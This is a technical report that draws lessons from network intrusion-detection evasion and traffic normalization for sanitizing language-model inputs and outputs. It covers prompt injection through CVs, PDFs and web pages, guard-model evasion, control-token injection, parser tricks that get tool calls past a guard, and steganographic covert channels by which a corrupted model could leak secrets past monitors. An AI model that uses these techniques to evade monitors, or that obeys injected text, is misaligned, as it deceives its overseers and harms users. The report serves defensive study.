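# Lessons from network traffic normalization for sanitizing the inputs and outputs of language models

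## Why a monitor and its target can read one message differently

Network traffic normalization rewrites Internet traffic entering a site so that every machine there reads it the same way. Network engineers developed it around 2000 because attackers could disguise their traffic from intrusion detection systems, the programs that watch a network for attacks. People who build on language models now have a related problem, because text written by strangers reaches the models through web pages, emails and uploaded files. Many builders add a sanitizer, a component that, for security, changes text entering or leaving the model. In both settings, the program that checks a message is usually separate from the program that acts on it, and the two can read the same message differently.

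### The monitor beside the wire

Computers on the Internet exchange data in packets, small blocks that each begin with a header of addresses and control information. Some links cannot carry large packets, so the Internet Protocol (IP) allows machines to split a packet into fragments. Each fragment carries an offset, which gives its place in the original packet. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), one level above IP, splits a stream of bytes into segments and gives each a sequence number. The recipient uses these numbers to reassemble the stream, even if segments arrive late, twice or out of order.

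A typical intrusion detection system of the 1990s was passive. It copied every packet that went by, tried to rebuild the conversation, and searched the result for strings typical of known attacks. One such string was "phf", the name of a web-server script that attackers used to break into machines, so a request beginning "GET /cgi-bin/phf?" raised an alarm. Such a system is a monitor, meaning that it watches for attacks in messages sent to someone else.

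*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) describes three ways to defeat a network monitor. In an insertion attack, the attacker sends packets that the monitor accepts but the target rejects, for instance because their checksum is wrong. If the monitor is searching for "phf", the extra characters break up that string in its copy of the request, while the target receives the original. In an evasion attack, the monitor discards packets that the target accepts, so its copy might shrink to "GET /gin/f", which matches nothing on its list. Insertion works when the monitor is laxer than its target, but making the monitor stricter than the target leaves it open to evasion.

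The third attack, denial of service, exhausts the monitor. An attacker can make it run out of memory by sending the first fragments of thousands of packets and never sending the rest. A passive monitor does not control the traffic, so it fails open, meaning that all traffic, including attacks, continues to flow when it crashes. A device in the path of the traffic can instead fail closed, which stops the traffic.

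Ptacek and Newsham tested these ideas on four commercial products: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and Network Flight Recorder. They sent the phf request to a real machine in various disguises to see which products raised an alarm. All four caught the plain request, even when it arrived one character per segment, but missed it in every fragmentation test that the researchers could run on them, including the easiest, which sent all the fragments in order. Network Flight Recorder could reassemble a fragmented packet, but it could not match a pattern in a TCP stream that arrived in fragments.

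### Three sources of ambiguity

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, investigated where such failures come from and found three sources of ambiguity. A message is ambiguous when two recipients can read it differently.

One is incomplete analysis by the monitor. A monitor that ignores fragments is simply unfinished, and more careful programming can in principle repair it.

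Another reason is that recipients handle the same packets differently. When fragments overlapped and carried different data for the same bytes in Ptacek and Newsham's tests, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data, while Linux and several other systems let newer data overwrite it in some positions. The monitor cannot determine from the packets which rule the target follows.

The last reason is that the monitor may not know the network's layout. Every packet carries a counter called time to live (TTL). Each router on the way subtracts one and drops the packet when the counter reaches zero. An attacker can set the counter just high enough for a packet to pass the monitor but expire before it reaches the target. To detect this, the monitor would have to know how many routers lie between it and the target.

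Better code cannot fix the last two, because the missing facts are not in the traffic. An operator can try to supply them, for example by telling the monitor which operating system runs at each address. The popular monitors Snort and Suricata have a setting for this, but it has proved hard to keep correct. In *Overlapping data in network protocols*, Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) tested all nine ways in which two pieces of data can overlap, on four families of operating system. For IPv4, the older and still common version of IP, Snort reassembled 11 percent of the cases differently from the target, Suricata 22 percent, and Zeek, which has no such setting, 25 percent. The standards for IPv4 and TCP neither forbid overlaps nor specify which copy to keep, and Windows and Linux have both changed their IPv4 behavior since the 2005 survey that the settings are based on.

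For TCP the settings worked much better, with one mismatch each for Snort and Suricata. But the follow-up study *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) tested three overlapping segments instead of two, and mismatches appeared again with current versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD. Only Snort paired with Windows still matched. The work of imitating the target has to be repeated for each new system and each new kind of test.

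### Sixteen readings

Handley and colleagues illustrate the problem with an attacker who sends eight one-letter packets, two for each of four positions in a TCP stream. The packets in each pair carry different letters, and the attacker sets their TTL counters so that only one reaches the target.

| Position | First copy | Second copy | Copy that reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | r | r |
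| 2 | o | i | o |
| 3 | c | o | o |
| 4 | t | e | t |

The target reads "root", the administrator's account on Unix machines. The monitor has all eight letters but cannot tell which four the target read. With two candidates for each of four positions, there are 16 possible texts, including "nice", "rice" and "root".

A monitor could follow every reading in parallel, which Handley and colleagues call bifurcating analysis. This works when the number of readings stays small however long the conversation lasts. For example, if the monitor of a remote login doesn't know whether Backspace or Delete erases a character, two parallel analyses are enough. In the eight-packet attack, the number of readings doubles with every position, so twenty ambiguous bytes give more than a million possible texts.

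The proposed alternative is a normalizer, a device in the path of the traffic that rewrites packets so that only one reading is left. For this attack, it could remember the first letter sent for each position and replace any conflicting later letter with it. The packet that carried "r" would continue to the target with its higher counter but would now carry "n", so the monitor and the target would both read "noct".

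The normalizer's output, "Noct", is neither the attack nor an innocent message. Producing it did not require determining what the sender meant. A correctly working sender does not put two different bytes in one position, so the rewrite harms no legitimate conversation. The monitor can now search exactly the text that the target will receive.

### Someone has to define "equivalent"

The general name for this kind of operation is canonicalization: replacing a message by a single representative, its canonical form, chosen for all messages that count as equivalent. Write x ~ y for "x and y are equivalent". A function c is a canonicalization if it meets two conditions:

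- c(x) = c(y) exactly when x ~ y;
- c(c(x)) = c(x), so that a second application changes nothing.

Together the two conditions guarantee that the replacement is equivalent to the original. By the second condition, c gives the same result for c(x) as for x, so by the first, c(x) ~ x. *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited* (Fortnow and Grochow, 2009) gives sorting as an example. If two lists count as equivalent when they contain the same numbers, then 3, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 1 both become 1, 2, 3. The paper distinguishes a canonical form from a complete invariant, which has to meet only the first condition. A complete invariant is enough for comparing two messages, but a sanitizer also needs the second condition because its output has to stand in for the original.

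The definition takes the relation ~ as given, but which inputs count as equivalent depends on how they are used. Sorting a set of numbers loses nothing, but sorting a list of runners in order of finish loses the result of the race. Similarly, two network packets that differ only in their TTL counters are equivalent for someone loading a web page, and a normalizer can raise all low counters to one high value to remove the ambiguity about network layout. But this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that maps a route by sending packets with deliberately low counters. Handley and colleagues treat such cases as policy decisions for each site, which depend on its users and on the attacks it expects.

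A precise definition may still be hard to apply. Two logical formulas are equivalent if they are true in exactly the same cases, and Fortnow and Grochow note that checking this is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method. There isn't even an agreed definition of when two sentences mean the same thing to a given language model.

### A chain of readers

A language-model system can have many readers, as an example from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre shows. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) describes a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and then adds the CV. A candidate has hidden a sentence in the file instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text placed in data, such as a web page, email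 or CV, as if it were an instruction.

The CV has several readers as it passes through such a system, and any two of them can interpret the same content differently. A recruiter may open it in a word processor and look at the page. An extraction program pulls the text out of the file, and a guard model, which is a separate classifier, may inspect that text for attacks. A tokenizer converts the text into the numbered units a model reads, and the model produces an answer. Another program then displays the answer, or carries it out if it is a request to run a tool.

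A person and a text extractor often read the same file differently. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a spreadsheet cell that stores 1,000,000 but is formatted to display thousands, so a person sees $1,000 while common extractors pass on 1,000,000. Across ten extractors, Li found 31 places in Office files where the extracted content differs from what a person sees. In 19 of them, the model receives text that the person cannot see, which is evasion if the person is the monitor. In the other 12, the person sees text that never reaches the model, which corresponds to insertion. Li built five attacks on such differences, none of which contained an instruction, and each of the eight chat assistants and coding agents tested was misled by at least one.

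Unknown network layout also has a counterpart in language models. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, used 25 techniques to build PDF files whose visible page and extracted text differ. Seven commercial services were each vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. The result depended mainly on the software that prepared the file for the model, and less on the model itself, but users rarely know which software that is. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about police and corporate investigations. An examiner looking at a photograph does not see a sentence in its metadata, and the model receives that sentence only if the pipeline extracts metadata as text.

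A guard model and the main model can read a prompt differently even when they start from the same characters. Guard models tend to be small and to accept only short inputs. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to split a long prompt into windows and score each one separately. The main model still reads the whole prompt, so the guard resembles a network monitor that inspects fragments without reassembling them. The guard also wraps the prompt in its own template and converts it with its own tokenizer, as the setup in *HE-Guardrail* (2026) shows. Tokenizers differ enough that this report covers them separately later.

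### Where the comparison is exact, and where it is loose

The comparison fits best where ordinary programs parse structured text. When a model asks for a tool, it writes the request in JSON, a format of named fields. A guard checks the request and an executor runs it. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) tested an attack by someone who controlled a gateway between the model and the guard. The attacker rewrote a request so that it named two airline reservations, under field names that differed only in capitalization. The guard and the executor received the same bytes. The guard's parser ignored capitalization and kept the last field, which named the user's own reservation, so the guard approved the request. The executor matched the exact field name and cancelled another customer's booking, but the log recorded only the approved call.

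This is the same problem Ptacek and Newsham described, and it has the same cause, a standard that leaves room for different readings. Under the JSON standard, names "should be unique", but duplicates are not forbidden. The fix also resembles traffic normalization. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz parse each request once, drop every field that the approved tool description does not list, and protect the result from changes until it reaches the executor. None of their 7,412 crafted inputs got past this defense.

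The CV attack needs no such disagreement, because the candidate could write the sentence in ordinary black type and the recruiter, guard and model would all read the same words. A normalizer would have nothing to resolve, and the attack would still work because the model obeys the sentence. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that by passing the text to the database through a channel that never executes it. A language model has no such channel, since it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. *AgentSecBench* (2026) identifies the same weakness, noting that conventional programs separate instructions from data with access checks and fixed control flow, while in many agents that separation exists only as a sentence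 in the prompt.

The monitor's job is also harder with language models. Once network traffic is unambiguous, a monitor can easily search it for "phf", because the attack has to contain that string, but an injected instruction can take any wording. *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by a language model, tested a keyword filter, and "Abandon current objective" passed because "abandon" was not on the list. A command with the misspelling "zon3" also passed, but the model ignored it in all 30 trials. Replacing the keyword filter with a guard model helps only partly. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models can give different safety scores to two sentences with the same meaning.

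Steganography, the hiding of a message inside an ordinary-looking one, departs further from the network case because the recipient cooperates with the attacker, whereas normalization assumes an unwilling target. A model that an attacker has corrupted might leak a password through its choice between "big" and "large" at agreed places in a summary. Everyone reads the summary correctly, but the attacker's accomplice can also recover the password from the word choices. They serve as a covert channel, a way to pass information through a feature of a message not meant to carry it. Handley and colleagues conceded in 2001 that if an attacker controls the machines at both ends of a connection, a monitor or normalizer can do little to stop covert channels between them. An intermediary can still alter the features that might carry a hidden message in order to destroy it, and one that does this is called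 an active warden.

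## Listing every ambiguity before choosing a fix

A normalizer that repairs conflicting TCP data, as in the "root" example, still leaves an attacker every other ambiguity in the protocol. Handley and colleagues therefore looked for a way to find all of them, including those that no attacker had used yet. Their method was to walk the header. They took the header of each protocol, went through it field by field, and asked the same questions about every field:

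- What values can it take?
- What do those values mean?
- How could an attacker use them?
- What could a normalizer do about it?
- How would that affect end-to-end semantics, which is what sender and recipient rely on a message to mean, whatever devices lie between them?

An Internet header has a fixed layout, so a walk through its fields has a definite end and nobody can overlook one. Handley and colleagues published the full walk for IPv4 and applied the same method to TCP, to UDP (a simpler alternative that does not resend lost data) and to ICMP (which carries error reports and test messages such as pings). They stopped there because a monitor cannot track the state of every application on every machine behind it.

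### Three examples from the IPv4 header

The total length field gives the size of the packet in bytes, but the recipient can also count the bytes that arrive. If the field gives 60 and 80 bytes arrive, some machines will read 60 bytes, some will read 80, and some will discard the packet. An attacker can therefore use the last 20 bytes to show the monitor data that the target ignores, or to send the target data that the monitor ignores. The normalizer prevents this by trimming the packet to 60 bytes. If the field gives more bytes than arrived, the normalizer drops the packet because it cannot supply the missing ones. Neither fix harms traffic from correct senders.

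Fragmentation involves two fields, the offset and a flag that shows whether more fragments follow. Handley and colleagues treat them together because recipients interpret them together. The normalizer drops illegal combinations, such as a fragment that would extend past the maximum packet size of 65,535 bytes, which may crash some machines. Overlapping fragments with different data are harder to handle because operating systems differ in which copy they keep. For these, the normalizer reassembles the fragments and forwards the complete packet, splitting it again if the internal network cannot carry it whole. This doesn't change the meaning of the traffic, because any router is allowed to do it, although routers normally don't.

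Reassembly lets an attacker fill the normalizer's memory with incomplete packets, just as with a monitor. The normalizer can limit the memory it uses for fragments and discard the oldest when that memory runs out. Losing an occasional packet this way is acceptable because IP doesn't guarantee delivery.

The last example is padding, which fills the space after a list of IP options. Recipients ignore it, and Handley and colleagues could not see how anyone would use it for evasion. It could serve as a covert channel, but so could many other header fields, and they did not consider closing such channels part of a normalizer's job. They still recommend setting the padding to zero, because doing so has no effect on legitimate traffic.

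### Seventy-three normalizations

The walk produced 73 normalizations: 24 for IP, 38 for TCP, 9 for ICMP and 2 for UDP. The researchers' own normalizer, a program called norm, performed 54 of them. The other 19 were still unwritten or untested, including the one for padding. Grouped by what happens to the packet, the list looks like this:

| Action | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the packet | 35 | The checksum is wrong |
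| Clear a field or set it to zero | 13 | A reserved bit is set |
| Remove an option | 11 | An option that is legal only when a connection opens appears later |
| Trim data | 7 | The packet is longer than its length field allows |
| Rewrite a value or data | 5 | Resent data differs from the first copy |
| Reassemble | 1 | The packet arrives in fragments |
| Send an extra packet | 1 | The normalizer checks whether a connection has really closed |

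In 66 of the 73 cases, the normalizer only removes or blanks something. Many of these cases involve packets that no correct sender would produce, which makes the decision easy. Others affect legitimate features. Most of the 73 fixes are optional so that each site can choose which to apply.

Going through every field also revealed a problem unrelated to evasion. Each IP packet carries an identifier, and many operating systems simply added one for every packet they sent. This let an attacker find out which services a victim was running without revealing the attacker's address. The attacker sends the victim a connection request that gives an uninvolved third machine's address as the sender. If the service exists, the victim replies to the third machine, which sends a rejection because it never asked for a connection. If the service doesn't exist, the third machine sends nothing. The attacker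 pings the third machine throughout and checks whether the identifiers in its replies skip a number, which would indicate that it sent a rejection. Handley and colleagues propose that the normalizer encrypt the identifiers, in a way it can reverse, so that outsiders cannot count them.

### Normalizing without a known attack

Zeroing the padding follows from Handley and colleagues' general rule to normalize everything that one can see how to normalize correctly, even without a known attack. Packet tricks are subtle, and a defender will probably overlook some, but may still stop them by having "normalized away the degrees of freedom to express the attack".

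In 2025, researchers were still finding new combinations of overlapping data that monitors and operating systems interpret differently. A site that had reassembled all IP fragments at its border since 2001 would not have needed to know about the combinations involving IP fragments, because its machines would never have received overlapping fragments.

The correct fix can be hard to determine. One bit in the IPv4 header must be zero, so a packet with that bit set violates the standard and a normalizer could justifiably drop it. Handley and colleagues clear the bit instead, because engineers might someday give it a use, and users would then lose only the new feature rather than the whole connection. Engineers had just reassigned other header bits to signal congestion, and firewalls not updated for the change might drop packets that used them.

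A packet that is marked "don't fragment" but is itself a fragment also violates the standard. Handley and colleagues drop such packets and list no side effects, but there are some in practice. The developers of DragonFly BSD, a free operating system, strongly recommend normalizing all incoming packets, and their firewall manual refers readers to the 2001 paper. But they warn that some systems send and expect these fragments when sharing files over a network, and they provide an option for that case. Some multiplayer games also have trouble connecting through the normalizer. The rule still seems a good default, but "no effect on legitimate traffic" is a prediction that a builder should check against real traffic as well as the standard.

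Checking every header field for ambiguities doesn't guarantee a fix for each one. No normalizer can correctly resolve the ambiguity in TCP's urgent pointer, for example, because the pointer's meaning depends on the application that receives the data.

### The protocol scrubber

A second group, Malan, Watson and colleagues, had the same basic idea at about the same time and published a TCP/IP "protocol scrubber" in 2000. Each group credits the other with independent work. *Protocol Scrubbing* (Watson, Smart and colleagues, 2004) describes a device that, like the normalizer, overwrites conflicting resent data with the first copy. The scrubber discards any segment that arrives after a gap in the stream and relies on the sender to resend it, which saves memory.

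Watson and colleagues considered it impractical to describe every aspect of a well-behaved TCP/IP implementation, so they concentrated on reassembly, which they judged the most difficult part. They credited Handley's group with trying to identify every ambiguity systematically. They added a "fingerprint scrubber", which hides the small quirks that let an outsider recognize a machine's operating system. At the time, one freely available tool could recognize 15 versions of Linux from such quirks.

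### The same walk for a prompt

A prompt has no packet header to check field by field, so the nearest equivalent is to trace the path that content takes from a file, web page or tool to the model. At each step, one can ask which readers might interpret the content differently, what a sanitizer could do, and whether any written specification defines the right answer. The resulting list is less certain to be complete than one made from a header, because a prompt has no fixed layout.

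| Part of the prompt | Readers that may disagree | Possible action | Does a written specification define the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte encoding | A program that decodes all the bytes together and one that decodes them in pieces | Reject or replace invalid bytes | Yes, the Unicode standard |
| Code points | A person, a keyword filter and a tokenizer | Convert the text to one Unicode normalization form | Partly: Unicode defines the forms, but not which one to use |
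| The tokenizer's own normalization | A guard model and the main model | Apply the main model's normalization before the guard reads the text | Only for one model, in its configuration |
| Control markers | The program that assembles the prompt and the tokenizer | Encode markers in untrusted text as ordinary characters | Only for one model, in its prompt template |
| Markup and hidden page text | A person looking at the page and an agent reading its source | Remove text that the page does not display | Only for what a browser displays, not for what a model should read |
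| Image resizing | A person viewing the original and a model receiving a smaller copy | Show the person the smaller copy | No |
| Wrappers around tool results | The program that adds the wrapper and the model that reads it | Label the contents as untrusted | No: a template gives the format, but not how far to trust the contents |
| Text split across turns or documents | A guard that checks each piece and a model that reads them all | Check the pieces together | No |

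The sources in the last column become narrower down the table, from an international standard to the settings of individual models, and at the bottom there is nothing to consult.

### From bytes to tokens

Most text on the Internet is in UTF-8, an encoding that represents each character by one to four bytes. The Unicode standard lists every valid sequence, so a sanitizer can identify invalid ones with certainty. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program can then reject the text, drop the bad bytes or replace them with a special symbol, and that the standard includes a procedure for replacing them. The rule of normalizing without a known attack is easy to apply here, because a sanitizer can reject invalid bytes without knowing how an attacker might use them.

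Two readers can still disagree if one of them decodes the text in pieces. Write d for the function that turns bytes into characters. The opening letter of the *Rigveda*, a Sanskrit text, consists of the bytes E0 A4 85, and one common tokenizer splits it after A4. Decoding the whole sequence gives the letter. Decoding the two tokens separately gives only replacement symbols, so

d(E0 A4 85) ≠ d(E0 A4) followed by d(85).

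Firestone and colleagues prove that decoding pieces separately and joining the results does not always give the same text as decoding them together. Several programs that serve language models, including the widely used vLLM, had produced garbled text because their developers assumed that it did. As with IP fragments, the safe approach is to join the pieces before decoding them.

Code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters, leave more room for choice. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" look the same but have different numbers, so a keyword filter can miss a word that a person would recognize. Unicode defines four normalization forms exactly, but a builder has to choose the one that suits the application, and none of them merges those two letters. Tokenizer developers have made different choices. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models identical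 except for their tokenizers, which differed in Unicode normalization among other things. They then altered simple questions in ways that real users might, such as by swapping in lookalike letters. None of the tokenizers worked well with decorative Unicode styles, such as circled letters.

A tokenizer may also change the text before splitting it. Hugging Face's *Components*, part of the documentation for a popular tokenizer library, lists normalization as an optional step. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes a normalizer for the BERT family of models that removes control characters and converts all text to lowercase by default. A guard model using this normalizer would not receive the differences in capitalization that the main model receives.

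This case has a right answer, because a model should receive text in the same form as its training text. But that form may be recorded only in a configuration file, and the record can get lost. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model trained on lowercase text. When the developers converted the model to another file format, the new tokenizer lost its normalization step. Accuracy on a test of predicting missing words was 25.0 percent with the faulty tokenizer and 45.3 percent once they restored the step. Nothing had crashed, so if they hadn't checked the tokenizer, they might have concluded that the model was weak.

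Control markers are reserved tokens that tell a model where a system message, user turn or tool result begins or ends. Each model's prompt template determines which markers it uses, and text from a stranger should never produce one. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) found in *Nameless Tokenization* that all 256 chat tokenizers they examined converted a marker typed into a user's message into a real control token. They also generated 16,415 variations on the markers, using capitalization, extra spaces, invisible characters and alternative Unicode forms, and 27.3 percent of these still produced a real control token. The rows of the table therefore interact, and a sanitizer that looks for markers has to account for what the tokenizer will later do to the text.

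### From pages to meaning

A web page may not be a single message to normalize, because a site can send different versions to different visitors. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher. Of these sites, 74 percent sent the same page both times, 5 percent sent the declared AI agent an altered page, and 21 percent refused it. A sanitizer that receives only the agent's copy cannot detect the difference.

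Agents also read the same page in different ways. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes agents that look at an image of the page from those that read its underlying structure or the version prepared for accessibility software. An agent that looks at the image may have to scroll to find a button, while one that reads the structure may find it immediately, along with text that no person would see.

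A sanitizer can look for hidden text. The browser extension in *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) compares each piece of text in the page's structure with the style the browser gives it, to detect text that is transparent or extremely small. Web standards make this possible because they define how a browser should display a page, though they don't define what a model should read. Chen and colleagues count image descriptions and page titles as hidden text, along with comments and invisible characters. That is sensible for measurement, but a sanitizer that deleted all of these would remove the descriptions that blind users rely on.

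Even a canonical form that looks neutral, such as plain text, can make a model more likely to obey instructions planted in a web page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and other sources, and confirmed more than 15,000 instructions aimed at AI systems. About 70 percent were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. The study then tested 13 models on pages in four formats. Plain text was the riskiest, with some smaller models obeying up to 8 percent of the instructions. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. Removing the markup apparently removed clues that a sentence was not part of the main text.

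Images raise the same problem and lack even a display standard. Many services shrink large images before a model receives them, and the result depends on the scaling method. A pattern that looks like noise in the original can become readable text in the smaller copy. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) adds that builders commonly treat text extracted from an image as neutral, although it may come from an attacker.

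Tool results usually reach a model inside a wrapper of markers. A marker's characters can arrive either as a genuine control token or as ordinary text, and the logs look identical in both cases. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, examined the setting that builders normally use to turn typed markers into ordinary text. The setting works only on tokens that the model's configuration declares "special", and 33 of the 67 distinct configurations they found among popular chat models left out the markers around tool results. A builder can correct the configuration, but this only establishes where the tool result begins and ends. The wrapper is the same whether a search tool returns a page of facts, a page of instructions that the user wants to follow, or an attack.

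Splitting a text across turns or documents resembles IP fragmentation, but sentences in separate documents lack the numbers that show which pieces of a packet belong together and in what order. In tests on commercial models in August and September 2025, Schwarz found that an instruction could persist through a conversation and take effect later, after a harmless message. Models also inferred a plan from scattered hints and began to work it out, although no single message had asked for it. Schwarz recommends labeling each piece of text with its source and rechecking a plan before the model acts on it. These measures restrict what the model may do with the text without changing the text itself.

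A sanitizer could normalize such a conversation only if it could identify which inferences the user wanted the model to draw. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) explains that a builder cannot simply forbid all inferences, because people use language models to interpret unfamiliar instructions and arguments. Limiting what may influence a model can also limit what people can discover with it.

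## Making the filter and the model read the same text

A builder who finds an ambiguity in a message can rewrite the message to remove it, as a normalizer does, or leave the message unchanged and give the monitor enough information to read it as the recipient will. Network engineers tried both and still disagreed years later about which was better. Developers have the same choice whenever a guard model inspects text on its way to another language model.

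### Learning how the recipient reads

The most direct way to find out how a machine reads its traffic is to run the monitor on that machine, where it can inspect data the operating system has already reassembled. Handley and colleagues agreed that this removes the ambiguity, but set it aside because a site would need a monitor on every machine instead of a few on its main links. They also considered giving the monitor a database of all the machines at the site, but feared that the monitor would need a model of every variant of every operating system and application in use.

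In 2003, Umesh Shankar and Vern Paxson, one of the normalizer's inventors, presented Active Mapping, a system that builds such a database for IP and TCP alone. It sends test packets to each machine on the network. Some measure how many routers lie on the way, and others contain conflicting data, so that the machine's reply reveals which copy it kept. When the monitor reads traffic to a machine, it looks up the results for that machine's address. Shankar and Paxson mapped about 6,700 machines and found wide variation in how the machines handled such packets.

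The attack that spells "root" shows how this information helps a monitor. In Handley and colleagues' example, the packets carrying n, i, c and e had TTL values of 17, 15, 19 and 17, and a packet needed at least 20 to reach the target. A monitor with the distance on record can ignore those four letters and recover "root". It can then report what the attacker tried to do, whereas a normalizer would have turned the same packets into "noct". However, the attack still reaches its target. The database can also be temporarily wrong if routes inside the site change, and Handley and colleagues noted that an attacker might be able to trigger such a change.

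The idea soon reached Snort. In *Frag3 in CVS HEAD*, a message to Snort's users, Roesch (2004) announced an experimental component for target-based reassembly, which means reassembling fragments the same way the target does. He credited the paper on Active Mapping. Snort's *README.stream5* lists 13 TCP policies, most named after operating systems, which an administrator assigns to ranges of addresses. Any machine without an assignment gets the default policy, which is the BSD policy unless the administrator chooses another.

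Keeping these assignments correct was the hard part. In *frag3 configuration*, Hin (2005) asked other Snort users for advice about a network with room for some 65,000 addresses and different operating systems throughout, where assigning policies by address was "almost impossible". Newer products can do some of this automatically. Cisco's *IP Fragmentation Exploits* describes an option that selects the policy using the information the system has about the target's operating system. But Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012) point out in *Evasion Techniques* that an address doesn't always identify one machine. Many machines can share an address, and a network can later give the same address to a different machine. Firewalls may also block the test packets, and busy routers may drop them.

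Someone asked on a mailing list whether Snort's decision meant that experts now preferred this approach. Paxson (2007), in *Re: Preventing layer 3/4 evasions*, replied that there was no consensus and that he leaned towards normalization, even though he had helped to invent Active Mapping. He wrote that a significant difficulty with Active Mapping was that the mapping information goes out of date.

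Later measurements support both sides to some extent. Aubard and colleagues found no way to evade a correctly configured Snort with two overlapping fragments on any operating system they tested, although insertion attacks still worked against some. Zeek uses a single policy for every target, and its results differed from the target's in 78 percent of the IPv6 cases, against 17 percent for Snort. Knowing the target therefore helps a great deal, but a target may not follow one fixed rule. Windows and Linux ignored all nine kinds of IPv4 overlap when the researchers combined them in one packet, but accepted six of the nine when each arrived alone, so a profile based on only one of these tests would be wrong for the other.

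### Following every reading at once

In bifurcating analysis, the monitor follows every possible reading in parallel, so it doesn't need a profile. The number of readings depends on whether the ambiguities are independent. Suppose a message has n ambiguous points with r possible readings each. The monitor has to follow r^n readings if the recipient may resolve each point differently, but only r, however long the message is, if one unknown setting determines them all.

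TCP's urgent pointer creates one of the ambiguities that are easier to track. It marks a byte in the stream as urgent, and the receiving application's settings determine whether it gets that byte with the rest of the data or separately. If someone sends "robot" with the pointer at the "b", one application reads "robot" and another reads "root". Both follow the rules, so a normalizer cannot determine which word the application will read without information about that application. But in every protocol that Handley and colleagues knew of, the application keeps the same setting for the whole connection. The monitor therefore only has to track two readings, and an attacker cannot add more by sending more urgent bytes.

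For the other kind of ambiguity, the attacker controls how many readings the monitor must follow, which is why Paxson called the method "fundamentally limited". Even without an attacker, a burst of strange but harmless traffic could overwhelm the monitor. Ordinary networks carry a fair amount of such traffic, including resent packets that contradict the originals.

The same strange traffic is also a problem for the simpler policy of raising an alarm whenever a message is ambiguous, as Zeek can do for overlapping data. Handley and colleagues warned that such alarms would often be false, and that even from a correct one the operator would learn only that an attack might be in progress, not which attack.

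### Old evasions in newer products

About a decade after the work on normalizers, Cheng and colleagues tested three inspection products (Snort, FortiGate and one from ZyXEL). They first checked that each product detected a plain attack, then disguised the attack with freely available tools. By then, the products handled most of the old packet tricks well. The researchers anonymized the two commercial products in the results.

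| Disguise | Product A | Product B | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack split into small TCP segments | Missed with segments of up to 91 bytes | Missed with segments of up to 357 bytes | Missed with segments of up to 2 bytes |
| Other packet tricks, such as low TTL values and wrong checksums (18 tests) | Detected all | Detected all | Detected all |
| Web addresses written in unusual ways (9 tests) | Same alerts as before | Same alerts as before | Alerts changed in all 9 |
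| Database attacks written in unusual ways (5 tests) | Missed 4 | Missed 4 | Missed 4 |

The output of the two commercial products showed that both normalized traffic. They raised TTL values to 64, reassembled fragments, removed options and dropped invalid packets. Snort instead tracked each connection and ignored packets that the target would drop. Both methods worked against the 18 packet tricks.

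The failures with small segments came from unfinished engineering. Cheng and colleagues could trace the failure in Snort because its source code was public. When the attack arrived in three-byte segments, Snort reassembled 484 bytes before searching them and found all four parts of the pattern it was looking for. With two-byte segments, it also put the data in the right order, but it searched after only 269 bytes, which did not yet include the last two parts.

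The database attacks are harder for a normalizer to handle, because the packets are unambiguous and the attack is disguised in the text they carry. All three products detected the attack despite extra spaces, but missed it when the text contained added comments or used a different encoding. A program can undo an encoding before searching the text, but its rules have to match the encodings the target accepts. For example, Microsoft's web server treated a backslash in an address as a slash and the Apache web server did not, so a product that applies the same rule to both will misread addresses with backslashes sent to one of them.

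One solution is for the monitor to get the decoded text from the recipient. Cheng and colleagues describe a design in which the web server decodes each address and sends the result back to the monitor to search. This makes the monitor as accurate as a host-based system for that one field, but it requires modifying the server.

### Web requests and web pages

Filtering application data also created new attacks, because a web request may pass through several servers that each parse it. In 2005, researchers described one such attack on HTTP, the protocol for requesting web pages. The attack, called HTTP request smuggling, exploits differences in how servers determine where one request ends and the next begins.

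HTTP version 1.1 has two ways to mark where a request ends. One header gives the length of the request's body in bytes. Another indicates that the body arrives in chunks, each with its own length, and that an empty chunk marks the end. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a request that has both headers, but with a stray semicolon in the one about chunks. An intermediate server, or proxy, ignores the invalid header, uses the length, and forwards everything as one request. The final server removes the semicolon, reads the body as chunks, and finds two requests. The hidden request can be for an administrator's page that the proxy would have blocked.

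The final server causes the problem by repairing the message after the proxy has checked it, so the server uses a different message from the one the proxy checked. Topcuoglu and colleagues call this kind of sanitization a "security anti-pattern". The same repair would have been safe if it had happened before the check and the proxy had forwarded the repaired version.

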